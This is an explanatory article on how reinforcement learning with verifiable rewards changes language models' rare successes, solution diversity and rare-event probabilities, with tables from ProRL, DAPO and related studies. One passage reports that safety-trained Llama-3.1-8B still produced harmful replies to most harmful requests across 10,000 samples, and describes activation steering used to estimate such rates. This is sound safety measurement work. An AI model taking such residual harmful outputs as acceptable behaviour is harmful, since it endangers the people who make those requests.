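If each response succeeds with probability s, the chance that n independent responses all fail is (1 − s)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no success:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Responses per question | Highest success rate compatible with no successes | Chance of seeing a 1 in 10,000 behaviour | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour |
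|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| 2,048 | 0.15% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 8,192 | 0.04% | 56% | 0.8% |
| 16,384 | 0.02% | 81% | 1.6% |

The bound applies only to the sampling settings the researcher used. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both used a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. In the worked example for temperature, a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of the most likely token from 90% to 99.7%, and top-p then removes every other token. The clarifying question would never appear, however many responses the researcher drew, even though the model starts one in 1,000 replies with the preferred token at T = 1.

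These settings can also exaggerate how much training removes. Suppose training changes a choice between two tokens from 80/20 to 90/10. The less likely token becomes half as common at T = 1, but at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95 it falls from 9% to zero.

### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues (revised October 2026) define a model's empirical support as the set of questions it solves at least once. They compare each trained model with the model it started from. A question is preserved if both solve it, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the starting model does.

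The researchers mainly studied ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained for an unusually long time, using clip-higher and other methods to encourage exploration. For the six models between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 responses to each maths question and 1,024 or 2,048 to most other questions. For OLMo-2, they used only maths questions and sampled 256 responses to each.

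| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

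Every model lost more questions than it gained. As with rescued and lost prompts, chance alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses. The differences for Phi-4 and OLMo-2 are small enough to be chance, but those for the two ProRL models are not. ProRL-v2's starting model could solve about three times as many questions as it couldn't, so ProRL-v2 had more to lose than to gain. It lost 6.8% of the questions that the starting model could solve and gained 5.7% of the rest.

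Some lost successes may have been lucky guesses. Most of the checks look only at the final answer, and Wu and colleagues warn that even infrequent false acceptances matter over thousands of attempts. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, ProRL-v1 lost 26 questions and gained 3. A model that gives many different answers to a factual question will sometimes hit the right one by chance. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses on GSM8K by reading the solutions to problems that each model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 with at least one valid chain of reasoning, so guessing explains few of its rare successes there.

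Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with DAPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions. The table gives the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
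| AMC 2023 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

DAPO lost more questions than it gained on four of the six benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning had no net loss on any of them, although it still lost 50 questions while gaining 101. The written solutions used for fine-tuning can contain steps that the model would almost never sample, so the model can learn those steps without sampling them first. On a single attempt, however, DAPO was more accurate than fine-tuning on three benchmarks, including Minerva, where it scored 40.8% compared with 36.0%.

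The losses grew as training continued. By step 30, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with DAPO had gained 13 OlympiadBench questions and lost 22. By step 300, it had gained only 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model briefly solved more questions than at the start but ended with fewer. A developer who wants to keep rare successes therefore has a reason to evaluate earlier checkpoints as well as the last one.

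Token entropy did not reveal these losses. Wu and colleagues also measured answer entropy, the entropy of the final answers across 32 responses. ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while its answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Part of the fall in answer entropy is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. But token entropy can rise while a model reaches fewer distinct answers, and developers often take that rise as a sign that clip-higher is working.

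### Rare successes that became common

A question counts as preserved whether the starting model solved it half the time or once in 8,000 attempts, so this category doesn't show the change in success rate, which matters most for rare behaviour. The results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, include both extremes. Each cell gives the share of questions solved by the starting model, then by ProRL.

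| Task | 1 attempt | 256 attempts | Most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0%, 18% | 36%, 100% | 100%, 100% (8,192) |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0%, 88% | 29%, 100% | 90%, 100% (4,096) |
| Boxnet, with answers as structured lists | 2%, 10% | 21%, 33% | 35%, 49% (16,384) |
| Transforming rows of digits | 1%, 4% | 40%, 57% | 57%, 68% (2,048) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4%, 28% | 32%, 30% | 40%, 30% (1,024) |

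On the dice task, the starting model failed all 2,048 attempts on 46% of questions, so its success rate on most of these was probably below 1 in 1,000. After ProRL training, the model solved 92% of the dice questions within eight attempts. This is the clearest case in these counts of training making rare successes common.

ProRL's training data included Reasoning Gym tasks. The starting model sometimes solved the easier questions of a given type, and training on those could have helped it solve the harder ones, because both depend on the same parameters.

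On graph colouring, boxnet and the digit task, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have made the model better at combining steps it could already do separately, or at writing answers in a form the checker accepts. They relaxed the format rules to be fair to the starting model, but some differences in format may remain. The scores at the largest numbers of attempts are also somewhat uncertain. On graph colouring, the starting model's score jumps from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 76% at 2,048, but doubling the number of independent attempts should raise it to at most about 65%.

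The leg-counting task shows the opposite result. ProRL solved 30% of the questions with two attempts per question and still 30% with 1,024. Training had made its answers so consistent that further attempts solved no more questions, while the starting model kept solving new ones as attempts increased.

### The dispute over new abilities

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones. They compared base and trained models on maths, programming and visual problems, usually with up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

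Several of their further tests bear on the remedies:

- Six algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results. The gap between the trained model's single-attempt accuracy and the base model's pass@256 was between 42.6 and 43.9 points on held-out problems.
- Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its coverage slightly, but the base model still solved more problems.
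- Drawing 32 rollouts per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly.
- A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

The temperature test suggests that training does more than flatten or sharpen the distribution. Once training has moved probability away from a solution, raising the sampling temperature doesn't restore that solution's former rank. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

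*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reports that ProRL's developers disagree, arguing that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. Wu and colleagues describe a narrower position, in which base models overtake trained ones only in areas where the base models were already well trained, and RLVR can add much more elsewhere. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on the count by Wu and colleagues, which found the gains on selected tasks and the larger overall losses.

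Much of the disagreement depends on the number of attempts. With 256 attempts per question on the dice task, ProRL solves every question and the starting model solves only 36%, so training appears to greatly expand what the model can solve. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model also solves every question. Claiming that a base model can't solve a question therefore requires thousands of failed attempts, and even those only set an upper limit on its success rate.

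Yue and colleagues' counts are good evidence that training loses solutions with success rates of around 1%, but they can't rule out gains among much rarer ones. If training raised a solution's probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, 256 attempts would usually miss it both before and after training, and the question would count as unsolved by both models. Their claim that the base model was already likely to produce the trained models' reasoning also rests partly on comparing responses to only two problems.

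Other studies support parts of both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model solved after training but had failed before it when always choosing the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples and succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so these solutions were not rare before training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but problems it could no longer solve increasingly offset these gains. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new ones.

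The choice of training problems can affect whether pass@256 rises or falls after training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary RLVR left average pass@256 slightly below the base model's, while a curriculum designed around the limit of what the model could solve raised it above the base model's.

Most of these comparisons involve finished models or complete training recipes. ProRL's recipe changed several other things along with clip-higher, so neither its 48 gains nor its 175 losses can be attributed to clip-higher. Park and colleagues ran experiments that varied only the clipping bounds. These are better suited to measuring the effect of clipping, but they used at most 32 attempts per problem.

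### When correct answers become alike

A model can keep solving a question while losing all but one way of solving it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) measured this with ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. A program checks each response and identifies which solution it uses. The problems include colouring graphs, writing Python code and planning with a limited set of ingredients.

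Their measure, pairwise correct-mode diversity, is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem contain different solutions:

PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution c. PCMD is zero if all correct responses use the same solution and 0.5 if they divide equally between two. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't rise just because the model becomes more accurate.

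Training Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem lowered PCMD in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22. Larger models' responses were also highly concentrated. GPT-5.6 Sol responded 512 times to each of a set of Python problems that had several hundred solutions on average, but found only one to four solutions per problem. Raising the temperature at inference produced more solutions but sometimes reduced accuracy.

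PCMD is still a poor measure of very rare solutions. If one solution makes up 1 in 10,000 correct responses and another makes up the rest, PCMD is only 0.0002, so the rare one could disappear with almost no change in PCMD.

Re:Max preserves solutions by storing one example of each solution the model finds for a training problem. The trainer then repeatedly teaches the model to reproduce the stored examples, giving each the same weight however often the model had sampled it. Re:Max combines this replay with MaxRL, an algorithm that combines objectives for different numbers of attempts. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Adding the same replay to Dr. GRPO also improved accuracy and variety.

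Replay removes the factor p that makes rare actions hard to reinforce under the policy gradient. Replaying a stored token raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare token. The model therefore needs to find a solution only once, but that can still be difficult. These runs drew 16 responses to each prompt in each of eight passes, or 128 per prompt. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing among them.

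Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group responses into strategies by how training affects them. Two responses share a strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both react similarly to updates on the remaining responses. On maths problems, these groups largely matched solution methods that people would recognise as different.

They argue that common RLVR algorithms concentrate probability on one strategy until the model has too few strategies left to stay accurate. In their runs, accuracy rose at first and then fell abruptly under GRPO, DAPO and three other recipes, two of which had a divergence penalty. DAPO's looser upper clipping bound didn't prevent the collapse. Their analysis is consistent with the earlier odds formula, in which a large reward lead can overwhelm a fixed KL penalty.

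To detect the problem early, they compute the Mirrored Entanglement Index from the gradients v_i of the sampled responses' log-probabilities with respect to the logits:

MEI = ‖Σ_i v_i‖² / Σ_i ‖v_i‖²

The index is about 1 when the responses are unrelated and rises as their gradients align. In a GRPO run, it passed the warning threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell.

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, uses another language model to write several different strategies for each training problem before training. Each strategy starts a separate group of rollouts, and an extra term in the objective keeps any one strategy from growing much faster than the others. Accuracy rose by up to 13.4 points over the baselines on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models. As with supplied openings, an unusual strategy is available only if the other model writes it. A developer who wants the trained model to ask clarifying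 questions could include that as one of the strategies.

### Probabilities too small to count

Counting becomes impractical for a one-in-a-million behaviour, which would take about 3 million responses to find with 95% confidence. Importance sampling can estimate such a probability with far fewer. The researcher samples from an altered model q that shows the behaviour more often, and corrects for the alteration:

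P(behaviour) = average over y sampled from q of h(y) · p(y)/q(y)

Here p is the original model, and h(y) is 1 if response y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model asks a clarifying question in 1 of 10,000 replies and the altered model does so in half of its replies. Then 500 samples from the altered model contain about 250 clarifying questions, with an average weight of 0.0002, while 500 from the original would probably contain none.

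The methods differ in what they treat as random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, sampled random prompts and always took the model's most likely next token. They estimated how often this would be a particular token, for probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Their estimates measure how rarely a random prompt triggers the output, not how rarely the model gives a certain response to one prompt, which is what sampling at a higher temperature would change.

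Later work on prompts has the same limitation for this purpose. Searches through prompts often find no trigger and give an estimate of exactly zero, so Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, search through the model's internal activations instead. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only a model's replies to estimate how often artificial prompts make it write excessively long or repetitive text. Some of their estimates changed by up to a factor of 100 when they generated the prompts differently, so the figures are not rates for ordinary use.

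Other methods estimate how rare a response is for a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first counted harmful replies sampled at T = 1. Their description of the settings does not mention top-p. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always took the most likely token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Safety training had made these replies rare without removing them. But the count depends heavily on the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful reply within 10,000 samples, even if every reply were harmless.

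They then computed a vector from examples of safe and unsafe text and added it to the model's internal activations. This gave estimates as accurate as direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the model's parameters to make the event more common. They don't need examples of the event, but do need a score that shows which changes bring the model closer to it. They tested events as rare as 1 in a billion on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. They report that the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which changes sampled text piece by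 piece, found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests another approach on story prompts, including one where direct sampling estimated the event's probability at 9 in 100,000.

A developer could apply these methods to copies of a model saved before and after a change in temperature, entropy bonus or clipping bound. With estimates that may be off by a factor of 16, the developer could detect a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, but not a tripling from 1 in a million. Measuring smaller changes would require more samples or an altered model whose clarifying questions are more like the original's.
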